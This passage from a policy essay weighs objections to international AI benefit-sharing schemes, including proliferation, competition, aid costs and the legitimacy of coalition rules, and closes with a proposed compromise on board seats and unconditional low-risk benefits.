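The most serious objection is proliferation. Dennis and colleagues accept that the harm from wider access to dangerous systems could outweigh all the benefits. Once a developer has released a model for download, nobody can recall it. Even supervised access has weak points. The UN panel found that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. These are often the languages of the countries a benefit-sharing scheme would serve.

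Sharing could also speed up competition. If it narrows the gap between a leading country and the one behind it, the second country may decide it now has a chance of winning and take more risks. This objection applies to chips, training methods and unrestricted models, but hardly to money for schools or a tool that diagnoses crop disease. It is therefore a reason to choose the benefit carefully rather than to offer nothing.

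Cost is a more ordinary obstacle to benefit-sharing. In 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, and aid budgets have shrunk since. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits. That promise costs a company little while the profits are hypothetical, but it would influence few countries deciding now whether to sign an agreement.

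Some of the spending might also be unnecessary. Open models spread without any treaty, with hundreds of millions of downloads across more than 150 countries. But price still keeps many people from using AI models. In January 2025, moderate use of a leading model by a software developer cost about $18 a month, or 9% of average monthly income per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices per unit of use were falling quickly, so a subsidy fixed for ten years could end up paying for something almost free.

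The last objection is that the leading states would buy consent from countries that had no part in writing the rules. Seven major international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN each included every G7 member, while 118 countries had joined none of them. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) places benefit-sharing schemes within existing imbalances of power, especially the US-China rivalry. The UN scheduled its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for 6 and 7 July 2026, according to NBC Namibia. The dialogue gives every government a chance to speak, but not a vote on a coalition's decisions.

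Whether this is unfair depends partly on what the benefits are for. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes two views. One is that everyone bears some of the risk from AI and so should share the gains. The other is that benefit-sharing is a trade, as when countries receive payment for the use of their genetic resources.

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because inventors build on knowledge that people all over the world have created. If that is right, a coalition that offers benefits only to countries that sign is setting conditions on something they are already owed. South Africa made a similar complaint about climate finance. The counterargument is that a country that refuses all safety rules puts others at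 risk, and few moral claims are strong enough to require giving it a dangerous tool. A reasonable compromise would be to give low-risk benefits, such as medical applications, to every country unconditionally, and to reserve computing power and the most capable models for members.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat the claim to benefit as separate from any right to a say in governing the technology. The JETPs suggest that the two are hard to separate in practice, because donors decided alone what to offer, and mostly offered loans. Trager and colleagues would give non-leading states seats on their organisation's board. They also note that powerful states may stay out unless they have extra influence, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency guarantees board seats to the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would probably be needed to bring in the United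 States and China. Other members would then need enough votes to block changes to the rules or the benefits. Otherwise they would be relying on goodwill, which failed the JETP recipients.
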